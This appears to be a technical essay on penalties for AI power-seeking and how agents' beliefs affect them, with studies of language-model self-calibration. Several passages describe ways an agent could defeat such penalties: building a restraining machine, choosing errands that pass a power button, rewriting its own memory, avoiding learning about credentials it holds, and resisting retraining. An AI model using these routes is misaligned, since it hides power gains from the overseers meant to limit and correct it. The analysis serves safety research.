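Shah thought AUP's main strength was its use of auxiliary goals. An agent does not follow the best plan for these goals, so its estimates of how well it could achieve them can change even if it predicts everything correctly. He considered these estimates a good stand-in for power that is compatible with perfect beliefs.

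Auxiliary goals register lost options directly, but they still depend on discounting or on the baseline to register foreseen gains. Suppose the agent does not discount, and passes through a one-way gate that cuts it off from the button. The attainable value of the auxiliary goal falls from 100 to 0. No walk in a deterministic world could raise it from 0 to 100, because an agent that can reach the button later could already have planned to do so at the start.

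Shah also warned that an agent could game any stand-in for power. In one example Turner describes, the agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains it if it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. The attainable values of the auxiliary goals then stay the same, so the penalty is close to zero however much power the agent and its machine gather for the main goal.

To stop an agent from hiding power gains by sabotaging itself, Turner suggested measuring its ability to achieve its own main goal, which it can't sabotage without giving up what it wants. But the agent expects no change in this ability over time, so the penalty depends entirely on the baseline. Turner also proposed dividing the agent's gain relative to waiting by what it would lose by waiting, so that the penalty doesn't vanish when the differences are small.

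The division makes ordinary work look like a gain in power. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step the delivery robot takes toward the front desk raises the attainable value of the delivery by some amount, and waiting would have lost nine tenths of that amount. The ratio of gain to loss is about 1.1 at every step, so the penalty is slightly more than λ each time. The penalty would be the same for each step of a plan to take over the building, if that were the robot's best plan and the step earned no immediate reward. Shah objected that the proposal tells an agent to optimize its goal but not in the long term, which he did not consider a good stand-in for power.

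Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it specifies what is forbidden. Even then, he couldn't tell whether it allowed the manager to repair broken machines, make the workers stay longer, or buy steel that leads to fewer defects. Each of these makes the factory better at producing paperclips, and a manager who did none of them might produce very few.

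### Less informed reference beliefs

Designers could also compare the agent's estimate with one based on deliberately poorer beliefs. In Shah's examples, the agent works out what it could attain if it first did nothing, or moved at random, for some number of steps and then followed its best plan. The agent knows it will not behave like this, so the two estimates can differ even when nothing surprises it.

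How much the two estimates differ depends on the surroundings. Suppose the reference estimate is based on ten idle steps, and the agent does not discount. If the button will still be available after ten steps, both estimates are 100 and the difference is zero. If a porter will lock the room after eight, the reference estimate is 0 and the difference is 100. If the reference estimate is instead based on random movement near an open lift shaft, with a 30% chance of falling in, it is 70, and the agent is penalised for a gain of 30 merely for avoiding the shaft.

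Shah expected this kind of dependence on the environment and attributed it to the method's failure to use the agent's own understanding. This failure is clearest when the reference model lacks facts that the agent knows. Suppose an agent knows that a certain command, typed at a terminal in the basement, opens every door in the building. If designers measure the agent's power with a model that doesn't include the command, the penalty registers no gain when the agent reaches the terminal. Using the agent's knowledge would identify the terminal as important, but it would also bring back the original problem, since an agent that knows about the terminal may already have planned to go there.

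### What a human-level reasoner could exploit

Turner answered Shah that the conceptual version of AUP penalizes gains in power as people ordinarily understand it, a notion that his formal definition of impact does not fully capture. People ordinarily judge power by what a reasoner of roughly human ability could exploit, which is why the prisoner in front of the soldiers seems powerless. By that standard, an agent that acquires a great deal of money has gained power, even if it is optimal and expected the money.

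Measuring power by what a human-level reasoner could attain in the agent's place does solve the problem of the boxed agent. If that reasoner would find no way out of the box but could make good use of freedom, its attainable value is 10 inside and perhaps 80 outside. The penalty then registers a gain of 70 when the real agent escapes, however long it has been planning to.

The solution works because the human-level reasoner would not have found the escape plan. But the reasoner would also find a resource that is easy to reach. It would walk to the button as readily as the agent would, so without discounting, the penalty still doesn't register the walk. The standard also misses resources that only a more capable agent could use. If an agent obtains server records from which it could work out an administrator's password, but no person could, the human-level score stays the same.

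Shah also complained that if designers may rely on human judgments of power, they could just as well solve the problem by telling the agent to "be nice" or "do what I mean". Turner replied that power has nothing to do with human values in particular. Shah answered that "follow norms" doesn't either, and that penalizing power in this sense also requires knowledge about people. He granted that there is more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to people, but any such definition would again face his original objection.

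Turner still thought it worth asking whether reliably penalizing what people perceive as gains in power would be enough to make an agent safe. He later clarified that he was defending only the concept. He thought that even if the concept is right, this is only mild evidence that any actual formula would work for a superintelligent agent.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A reader of TurnTrout's talk suggested measuring how well the agent *expects* it would pursue each goal, and tested the idea on a button that grants omnipotence. Under this proposal, the agent predicts its own behaviour instead of assuming that it would follow the best possible plan. It normally expects the penalty to keep it away from the button. If it decides to take one step towards the button, it should conclude that it will probably take the remaining steps, so the penalty for the first step is large.

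Suppose the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of ever pressing a button worth 100, and that an unexplained step towards the button would raise this to 90%. Without discounting, the step raises its expected value from 1 to 90. A measure based on optimal plans would show no increase at that step. The rise is consistent with conservation of expected value because the agent must have thought itself very unlikely to take such a step.

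The reader also noticed a gap, which he called "plausible deniability". If the front desk is in the same direction as the button, the agent can take the first step to make its delivery and still expect the penalty to restrain it later. Its estimate stays near 1 until the routes diverge, which may be right beside the button. An agent that wanted the button would therefore have a reason to prefer errands that led past it.

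### Whether full-information power escapes the problem

Shah's objection also applies to full-information power, even though this measure does not depend on what the agent foresees. The optimal plans used to calculate it include whatever steps lead to a resource, so the figures for the button are the same whether or not the agent knows that the button exists.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general limit. Their measure starts from average optimal value, leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest to a reward per step:

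$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

If all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, and an agent can move with certainty between states *s* and *s′* in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.01. A robot that can pick up or put down a key card in one step therefore has almost the same POWER with the card as without it.

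If the agent can move from *s* to *s′*, then every plan that starts at *s′* is also available from *s* one step later. The move can therefore add at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ) to the agent's power, even if the agent can never return to *s*. Reaching a resource five steps away can add at most five times as much, or 0.05 in this example. The limit is the same for a key card as for a data centre, and it approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient.

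Turner noticed a similar problem with boxing a superintelligent agent. Boxing hardly reduces what such an agent could attain with near-optimal plans, so he wondered whether anything short of switching it off would significantly change its optimal power.

Turner and colleagues avoid the paradox by defining power-seeking as a comparison between actions available in the same state. At the fork with one dead end on the left and three on the right, going right counts as seeking more power (0.75, compared with 0.50 for going left). But an agent at the fork has a power of 0.80, because it can reach all four dead ends and the best of four averages that much. Going right therefore lowers its power to 0.75.

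If the agent can wait at the fork without reward, AUP measures an absolute change of 0.05 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the penalty is six times as large for the choice that leaves the agent with less power. Going right counts as a gain (of 0.25) only if the agent would drift left by doing nothing.

The same is true of the robber's entry into the vault. Once the guard has left the door open, the robber's best plan is to walk in and type the right code, so his full-information power is already close to 1 while he stands outside. The penalty registers a large gain when he enters only because the guard would come back and shut the door if he hesitated.

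Informed power can rise more freely, because it counts only the plans the agent would choose. When the delivery robot that underrates its key card learns that the card opens the workshop, its informed power rises from 0.58 to 0.81. This rise is possible only because the robot's earlier plan was worse than the best one available. As an agent gets better at predicting and planning, its informed power approaches its full-information power, and foreseen gains disappear from both.

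Shah suggested that a better definition might come from studying power among several agents. An agent cannot be "larger" than a world that contains others like it, so it cannot have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen. Other agents will sometimes surprise it, which will change its estimate of its own power.

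## What each penalty does when the agent's beliefs are wrong

An agent's mistaken beliefs, like its foresight, can hide a gain in power from a penalty. The agent may have something that gives it power without knowing it, or avoid something harmless because it wrongly believes that thing would give it power. The effect of either mistake depends on whether the designers penalize believed power or actual power.

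Suppose a software agent has to fetch a file from a company's network. The short route runs through an administrator's folder, earns a reward of 1.0, and leaves the agent with login credentials. The long route earns 0.8 and yields no credentials. If the credentials work, they open the company's main database and can raise the agent's power from 2 to 7. The designers compare each route with doing nothing, which leaves the agent's power at 2, and use a penalty weight of λ = 0.1.

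When the agent knows whether the credentials are live, penalizing believed power has the same effect as penalizing actual power. If the credentials are live, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which reduces the value of the short route to 0.5, so the agent takes the long one. If they have expired, there is no penalty and the agent takes the short route.

### Two mistakes about the same credentials

Now suppose the credentials are live, but the agent thinks they open only a test copy of the database. It expects no gain in power, so a penalty on believed power is 0. The agent takes the short route and gains access to the real database. A penalty on full-information power is 0.5, because some plan would use the credentials, whether or not the agent has thought of it. Under that penalty, the agent takes the long route.

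Informed power depends on what the agent would do with the credentials. If someone told it to change the company's records, it would look for another way in, because it thinks the credentials are no use for that. It would achieve no more than it could without them, so its informed power stays at 2 and it takes the short route without a penalty.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe that expired credentials are live. A penalty on believed power is then 0.5, so the agent takes the long route and loses 0.2 of task reward. This makes nobody safer, because the credentials don't work. Full-information power stays at 2, so an agent penalized for changes in it takes the short route. Informed power also stays at 2 if the agent can try the credentials, see them fail and carry on without losing time. If the failed attempt wastes time, informed power drops a little, and a penalty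 on absolute changes applies to the drop. But power cannot fall below 0 when no reward is negative, so this penalty is at most 0.2, and the short route is always worth at least as much as the long one.

| Target of the penalty | Live credentials that the agent thinks are for testing | Expired credentials that the agent thinks are live |
|---|---|---|
| Believed power | Penalty 0; takes the short route and gains access | Penalty 0.5; takes the long route and loses 0.2 |
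| Full-information power | Penalty 0.5; takes the long route | Penalty 0; takes the short route |
| Informed power | Penalty 0; takes the short route and gains access | Penalty 0 or slightly more; takes the short route |

In both cases the designers have to calculate the penalties on actual power themselves. If they show the agent the penalty for each route, and it knows that λ is 0.1, it can work out that a penalty of 0.5 means a gain of 5, and so that the credentials are live. At this weight it still takes the long route, but at any weight below 0.04 it would take the short route, now knowing that the credentials are live.

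Most mistakes are matters of degree. Suppose the agent thinks the credentials are live with probability *p* and loses nothing by trying them. Its believed power with them is 2 + 5*p*, so the penalty is 0.5*p* and the agent takes the short route whenever *p* is below 0.4. Informed power changes much more abruptly, because even an agent that puts the chance at 1% would plan to try the credentials. If they are live, that agent's informed power is 7 as soon as it has them, while its believed power is 2.05. Informed power stays at 2 only if the agent is so sure the credentials are dead that it wouldn't try them, or if it has some other reason not to.

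### When the agent finds out

Suppose the agent has taken the credentials for the test copy. Later it opens a configuration file and realizes from the database's address what the credentials are for. Its believed power and informed power both rise from 2 to 7, while its full-information power has been 7 since it took the credentials. A penalty on believed or informed power therefore penalizes the agent for learning the truth, while a penalty on full-information power penalizes it for acquiring the access.

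This gain counts against the do-nothing baseline only because the agent chose to open the file. If an administrator had emailed the agent to explain the credentials, the agent would have learned the truth whether or not it opened the file, and the penalty would be zero.

A penalty that arrives this late has little influence on the decision that created the risk. An agent that plans with its own model can't foresee a discovery that contradicts the model. An agent that learns from a penalty in training can do slightly better. If discoveries often follow pickups, reinforcement learning can attribute the penalty to the pickup, though less reliably as the delay grows. The agent more easily learns to avoid whatever came just before the penalty, which in this case was reading a configuration file.

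The agent's designers would presumably want it to report the credentials it discovered and give them up. But giving them up lowers its power from 7 to 2 compared with waiting, so a penalty on absolute changes adds another 0.5. Designers who want the agent to surrender unexpected access would have to exempt such losses from the penalty.

### Reasons to investigate and reasons not to

Suppose the agent's designers penalize believed power, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the credentials are live. It can try them without giving anything up. Before it chooses a route, a colleague offers to tell it whether they are live. If the agent doesn't find out, the short route is worth 0.75, so it takes the long one for 0.8. If it does find out, it can take the short route when the credentials have expired and the long one when they haven't. This averages 0.9, so the penalty gives the agent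 a reason to accept the offer.

A small change to the example gives the agent a reason not to ask its colleague whether the credentials are live. Suppose a failed login locks the agent out of the whole network and reduces its power to 0, and the agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that the credentials are live. Using them would give it an average power of 0.2 × 7, or 1.4. That is less than the 2 it has without them, so its plans would leave them alone. Its believed power therefore stays at 2, and it gets the full 1.0 for taking the short route. If the colleague told it the truth, it would get 1.0 in four cases out of five and 0.8 in the fifth, an average of 0.96, so it does better by not asking.

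An agent penalized for informed power would reason the same way if it understood how its designers calculated the penalty, because it too can avoid being penalized by not knowing what it holds. Under a penalty on full-information power, which the designers calculate and show to the agent, the agent earns 0.96 on average whether or not it asks.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI assistant that can either act on its own or wait for a human who may switch it off, where each of them sees only part of the situation. One of its theorems states that making either player better informed cannot lower their expected payoff, though in one example a better-informed human has the unexpected effect of making the assistant wait less often. The game does not penalise players for knowing more, but a penalty on believed or informed power does, so the theorem's conclusion need not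 hold under such a penalty.

The same three targets also treat investigation differently once the agent holds the credentials. Suppose it still thinks the chance is 20%, a failed login would still lock it out, and it can now run a safe check that reveals the answer. The penalties for running the check are:

| Target of the penalty | If the credentials are live | If they have expired |
|---|---|---|
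| Believed power | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Informed power | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full-information power | 0 | 0 |

The agent expects the check to raise its believed power from 2 to 3, because it sees a 20% chance of ending up with 7 and an 80% chance of staying at 2. This expectation is the same whether or not the credentials are live. Informed power rises by 5 if they are live and doesn't change if they aren't. If the agent's 20% estimate is well founded, the average penalty on informed power is also 0.1. Either penalty discourages the check unless the answer would help with the task. A penalty on full-information power leaves the agent free to investigate, but it also doesn't count any power the agent gains by learning.

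These are incentives that the agent can foresee. An agent that is *certain* that the credentials are for testing earns 1.0 under a penalty on believed power, and would earn only 0.8 if it knew they were not. The mistake raises its reward, but the agent has no motive to protect the mistake because it doesn't think it is making one.

Training could favour such mistakes even if no one intends it to. Suppose designers estimate what an agent believes about its power and subtract a penalty based on that estimate from its training reward. Versions of the agent that underrate the access they pick up will earn 0.2 more on each task of this kind than versions that judge it correctly, so training may push the agent towards underrating its access. It may equally push the agent towards internal states that the designers' method misreads, so that the agent knows what the credentials open but the designers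 underestimate what it knows.

### Judging later power by present or later beliefs

An agent that can alter its own memory could deliberately give itself a convenient false belief. Suppose it knows the credentials are live. Before taking the short route, it arranges for a program to rewrite its notes so that it will later believe the credentials open only the test copy.

Rewriting its notes to deceive itself helps the agent only if the penalty uses its later self's beliefs. If the agent judges its later power by what it knows now, it knows that the credentials will still open the database tomorrow. It therefore puts its later power at 7, and the penalty is 0.5 whether or not it rewrites the notes. If it judges its later power by what its later self will believe, that self will put its own power at 2, so the penalty will be 0 and the short route will score 1.0.

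In symbols, let *b* be the agent's present belief, *b*ₐ the belief it will hold after action *a*, and *M′*ₐ the environment that *a* leads to if the true environment is *M′*. The two scores are

$$\text{present beliefs: } \operatorname{avg}_{g}\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{M'\sim b}\left[V(\pi, M'_a, g)\right] \qquad\quad \text{later beliefs: } \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[P_{\text{bel}}(b_a)\right]$$

The two scores are equal for an agent that changes its beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to what it observes, because the plans on the left can respond to the same later observations that the beliefs on the right reflect. The scores differ only when something other than evidence changes the belief, such as a program that rewrites the agent's notes. Testing the penalty on agents that can't tamper with their memories therefore wouldn't show a designer which score the code computes.

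The closest formal work concerns goals, not beliefs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compared three ways in which such an agent might evaluate its future:

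- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Typing the command guarantees the highest possible score, and the proof shows that rewriting itself in this way is always an optimal plan.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and takes into account how its altered self would behave. An agent that gets full marks for any move would win fewer games, so the realistic agent leaves its utility function alone.
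- An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present plan whatever it does to itself. It has no motive to alter itself and none to avoid doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident.

Scoring power by the agent's later beliefs resembles the hedonistic agent's mistake, because in both cases the agent can improve its score by changing the part of itself used to compute it. The theorems don't cover this case, because Everitt and colleagues assume that altering the agent leaves its beliefs about the environment unchanged.

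The realistic agent's foresight also has a different effect when the agent wants to keep the quantity low. Suppose the designers penalize informed power, and the agent correctly predicts that after rewriting its notes it will never use the credentials. Its informed power will then be 2, even by its present estimate, so the agent can lower its penalty by forgetting. This may be harmless if the agent loses the knowledge permanently, because it has then given something up, much as if it had thrown away a key. But it could schedule a message to remind itself next month. An estimate that looks only a few steps ahead, rather than a month, would miss the power it will regain.

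One drawback of scoring by present beliefs is that they may be wrong. Hibbard notes that an agent can't recognize a more accurate model by looking ahead with the one it has, and must learn it from past experience. A penalty that reads numbers directly from the agent's model can also change when the agent's beliefs don't. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that two models can encode the same belief differently. One might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while the other might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining switches the agent from the first encoding to the second, a penalty that takes the first number as the chance that the credentials are live will read 0.1 instead of 0.9. The penalty falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and the agent starts taking credentials it used to refuse, even though it still believes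 they are 90% likely to be live.

An agent that foresees such a change may try to prevent it, even if the change is a correction its designers want, because its later self would act on scores that it now considers wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that plans as though it would always use its present model. Such an agent has no reason to protect or alter the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But it also doesn't account for how its later self will behave, so it may take credentials that it wouldn't use now but would use after retraining.

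### How far a small error can spread

The agent in the example is completely wrong about one fact, whereas a world model learned from data is more likely to be slightly wrong about many. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much such errors can distort the estimated value of a plan.

Let *e* be the model's largest error over a single step, measured by total variation, which is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true environment give to any event. If *e* is 0.01 and the model gives some event a probability of 30%, the true probability is between 29% and 31%. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows them. Then for any plan π,

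$$\left|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor. The reasoning has three steps:

1. On each step, the model puts at most *e* of its probability on the wrong next states.
2. Landing in a wrong state can change the value of everything that follows by at most 1/(1 − γ), which is the value of earning 1 on every step forever. After one step of discounting, a single error therefore changes the plan's value by at most γ*e*/(1 − γ).
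3. The model can make a new error of this size on every later step. Adding them up with discounting multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ) again.

If *e* is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If γ is 0.99, it can be wrong by up to 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the true value could be almost anywhere on the scale.

This overstates the danger for patient agents. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, the third step keeps adding new errors even after the model has misplaced all of its probability. They track how much of the model's forecast still overlaps with the truth. At least a fraction 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ remains after *t* steps. When the agent knows the rewards, this gives

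$$\left|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For the same one-in-a-hundred error, the limit is about 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and about 49.7 at γ = 0.99.

The limit can't be tightened, because a very simple environment reaches it. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step while it is logged in to a database. It thinks the session will last forever, but on each step there is a 1% chance that the server closes the session for good. With γ at 0.99, the agent values the session at 100, but it is worth only about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from changing how models learn rather than from sharper analysis of their errors.

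These limits also apply to power. If the model's estimate of every plan's value is off by at most *B*, its estimate of the best plan's value for each goal is also off by at most *B*, and so is the average over goals. The believed power of an agent that plans with one such model is therefore within *B* of its full-information power. Lobel and Parr also show that the plan with the highest value in the wrong model is at most 2*B* worse than the best plan in the true environment, so informed power is at most 2*B* below full-information power.

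A penalty compares two levels of power, and the agent might overestimate one and underestimate the other, so its estimate of the difference can also be wrong by as much as 2*B*. If the powers of 2 and 7 in the credentials example are on the 10-point scale for γ = 0.9, an agent whose model is never wrong by more than 1% per step can misjudge the gain of 5 by at most 1.65. It would expect a penalty of at least 0.33, so it would still take the long route. At γ = 0.99, the difference can be wrong by almost 100 on a 100-point scale, which makes the guarantee worthless.

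But the agent that mistook live credentials for test credentials expected no gain. Its model could be exactly right about every folder and every other login on the network, and wrong only about what happens when it uses these credentials on the main database. The simulation lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere, so this one step makes *e* equal to 1 and raises the limit to 9 on a scale of 10.

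### Plans the agent never tries

Designers seldom know a model's worst error. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out, training reduces the model's average error on the data that an agent has collected, and this says little about the worst error over every possible state and action. They also present a version of the simulation lemma that starts from the average error:

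$$\left|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

Here ε_m is the model's average error on the collected data, and ε_π measures how far the plan departs from the behaviour that produced those data. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

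The second term remains even if the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent chose between two actions with equal probability while it collected its data. For a plan that chooses one of them 52.5% of the time, the second term is about 10, which is the whole scale. If a plan includes an action that the agent never took, the divergence is infinite. These are upper limits, and the real error may be far smaller, but a good record on familiar behaviour guarantees little about other behaviour.

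An agent's power depends heavily on unfamiliar behaviour, because the best plans for its auxiliary goals may include steps it has never had a reason to take. For example, an agent that fetches files all day gets constant feedback on its estimates of how long that takes, but none on its estimates of what it could do to the company's records if it logged in to the main database.

A world model can still evaluate a plan the agent has never followed if the agent has taken each of its steps before, just as someone who knows each street in a town can work out a new route. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage over learning only the values of the agent's usual behaviour. The difficulty is greatest for plans that depend on a new kind of step, such as using a password for the first time.

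For such steps, the estimate depends on what the model assumes in the absence of data. Luo and colleagues describe two methods for small environments that make opposite assumptions:

- A simple counting method estimates each probability from how often the agent has seen a result. If the agent has never taken an action, the model treats every next state as equally likely and gives the action the lowest possible reward. An untried login then looks close to worthless, and a penalty on believed power may ignore it.
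- An algorithm called R-MAX assumes that an action the agent has not tried often enough leaves it where it is and pays the highest possible reward forever. Its purpose is to make the agent explore. With γ at 0.9, an untried login is worth 10.

If the login is the only action the agent hasn't tried, then under R-MAX's assumption the credentials appear to raise its power from 2 to 10. The penalty is 0.8, so the agent leaves them alone, which is cautious given its lack of evidence. But a large network has many untried actions, so the agent's believed power would be close to 10 before it found any credentials, and picking them up would add almost nothing. Full-information power has the same problem with the prisoner whose twitches might save him.

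More data of the same kind may not help, because models that make the same predictions about everything an agent has seen can differ on what it hasn't. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and records each patient's blood pressure. It has learned the effects of both treatments exactly. Treatment A works for 40% of its patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level.

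Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all of the system's experience equally well. In the model that matches reality, treatment B works for 80% of the new patients and treatment A for 20%. In the second model, A works for 80% and B for 40%. A system with the second model would have a perfect record but would then choose A, the wrong treatment. Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent BoMAI faces a similar choice between two models of its reward.

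The example also shows a limit on what designers can learn about believed power by watching an agent. Systems with either model behave identically before the second drug arrives, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which treatment they would choose afterwards. Likewise, an agent that knows its credentials are live and one that thinks they are for testing may fetch files in the same way. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out certain decisions, and that this is easier if the new situation was common in training. Unusual access is rare in training, so observers can infer the least about an agent's decisions in the situations where a power penalty matters most.

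The penalty can also keep an agent from discovering its mistake. Under a penalty on believed power, an agent that wrongly thinks expired credentials are live will avoid them every time it fetches a file. It loses 0.2 each time, or 20 over a hundred files, and never sees the failed login that would correct its belief. An agent that mistakes live credentials for test credentials collects them every time but sees no point in using them, so it doesn't discover its mistake either. Everitt and colleagues warn of a related problem with their realistic agents. Exploring usually lowers the reward that an agent expects, so it may alter itself to stop exploring.

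Designers could correct both mistakes by having the agent try the credentials in a sealed copy of the network with the penalty switched off. But if the agent remembers the test, it will also know which credentials work.

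## How accurately AI systems and their testers judge what the systems can do

Researchers have begun to measure how wrong AI systems are about their own abilities. Most have asked whether a language model can predict, before it starts a task, that it will succeed, which is a narrower question than the one a power penalty raises.

### Predictions made before trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate.

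Later work used longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes to existing software. The models could read the code before giving an estimate, but could not run or change it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, showed models only written descriptions of tasks that involve typing commands at a terminal. The tasks came from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

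| Model | Tasks | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% |
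| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% |

Overconfidence would matter less if the models could tell the tasks they can do from the ones they can't. A common score for this is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate of success to a task it solves than to one it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. Most of the models Barkan and colleagues tested beat guessing. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.64, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.62 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.53. These figures are rough because the tests used only 100 tasks, and the range for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

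On one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated its own chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

### Whether scale and experience help

Newer and larger models do not reliably estimate their own abilities more accurately. Barkan and colleagues found that generally more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but they found no such trend among Llama or GPT models. In the terminal tests, GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident and is far more capable than the two small models, but the models were also trained differently.

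Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure by offering each one nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each contract it accepted and fulfilled, lost $1 for each it accepted and failed, and could decline at no cost. Each contract had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

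Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. Its stated estimates also fell much less than its acceptance rate, a gap Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Even so, the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This supports the argument that an agent's motives depend on what it expects to achieve, and suggests that stated estimates are some guide to the beliefs behind a model's choices.

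Working on a task doesn't reliably correct a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. On 499 software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues instead had a second agent, built on the same model, judge the unfinished work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell to 17% by the three-quarter mark, below the true success rate of 27%, but it fell slightly more on attempts that later succeeded than on those that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that models' confidence averaged 77% halfway through long tasks, but they completed 31% of them.

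### Cases of underestimation

Models are sometimes underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew with difficulty, but that on one group of easy questions models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. These models were judging answers to questions, not predicting whether they could carry out a task.

They also underrate their speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates of how long they would take were four to seven times too long, and they often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found that more recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also tend to overestimate their running times.

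An agent's errors about how long a task will take affect its believed power, because attainable value discounts later rewards. If the delivery robot expects its three-step trip to take twelve steps, it values the delivery at 0.28 instead of 0.73, even if it is certain to arrive.

### What task success shows about power

A success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular answer is correct from the share of answers that would be correct over many attempts at the same question. The second is a closer measure of ability. A model that solves a problem half the time and estimates its success rate at 50% has judged its ability correctly, although any single attempt will either succeed or fail.

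When Suvarna and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 32 attempts at each TBLite task, it solved 85% of the tasks at least once. Its average prediction of 80% was much too high for one attempt and slightly too low for 32. But reaching 85% requires someone else to pick out the successful attempts. When Qwen3.5-9B had to choose among its own attempts, it picked a successful one for only 54% of tasks. GLM-5.2 did so for 65% when choosing from the same attempts. The gap between 54% and 85% resembles the gap between informed and full-information power, because a working solution exists but the model can't identify it.

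Power also covers many goals, and success at some tasks may be a poor predictor of success at others. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly even between prediction tasks based on the same data. Asking models to rate their own skill from a description of the task was a comparatively unreliable way to predict how well they would do.

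A power penalty depends on *changes* in power, so an agent that overestimates its power by the same amount with and without a resource will still calculate the penalty correctly. There is a little evidence that such errors partly cancel. From TBLite to the harder collection, Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rate fell by 20 points and its average prediction fell by about 17. But this compares easy tasks with hard ones, rather than an agent with and without a resource such as a password.

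The errors can't cancel when an estimate is already near its maximum. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro, which expected to solve 99% of its tasks, gained a resource that let it solve all of them. If power were its success rate on these tasks, its believed power would rise by 0.01, and at λ = 0.5 the penalty on believed power would be 0.005. Its actual success rate would rise from 22% to 100%, so the penalty on actual power would be 0.39. Overconfidence can make a penalty on believed power too small, because the agent thinks it can already do what the resource would make possible.

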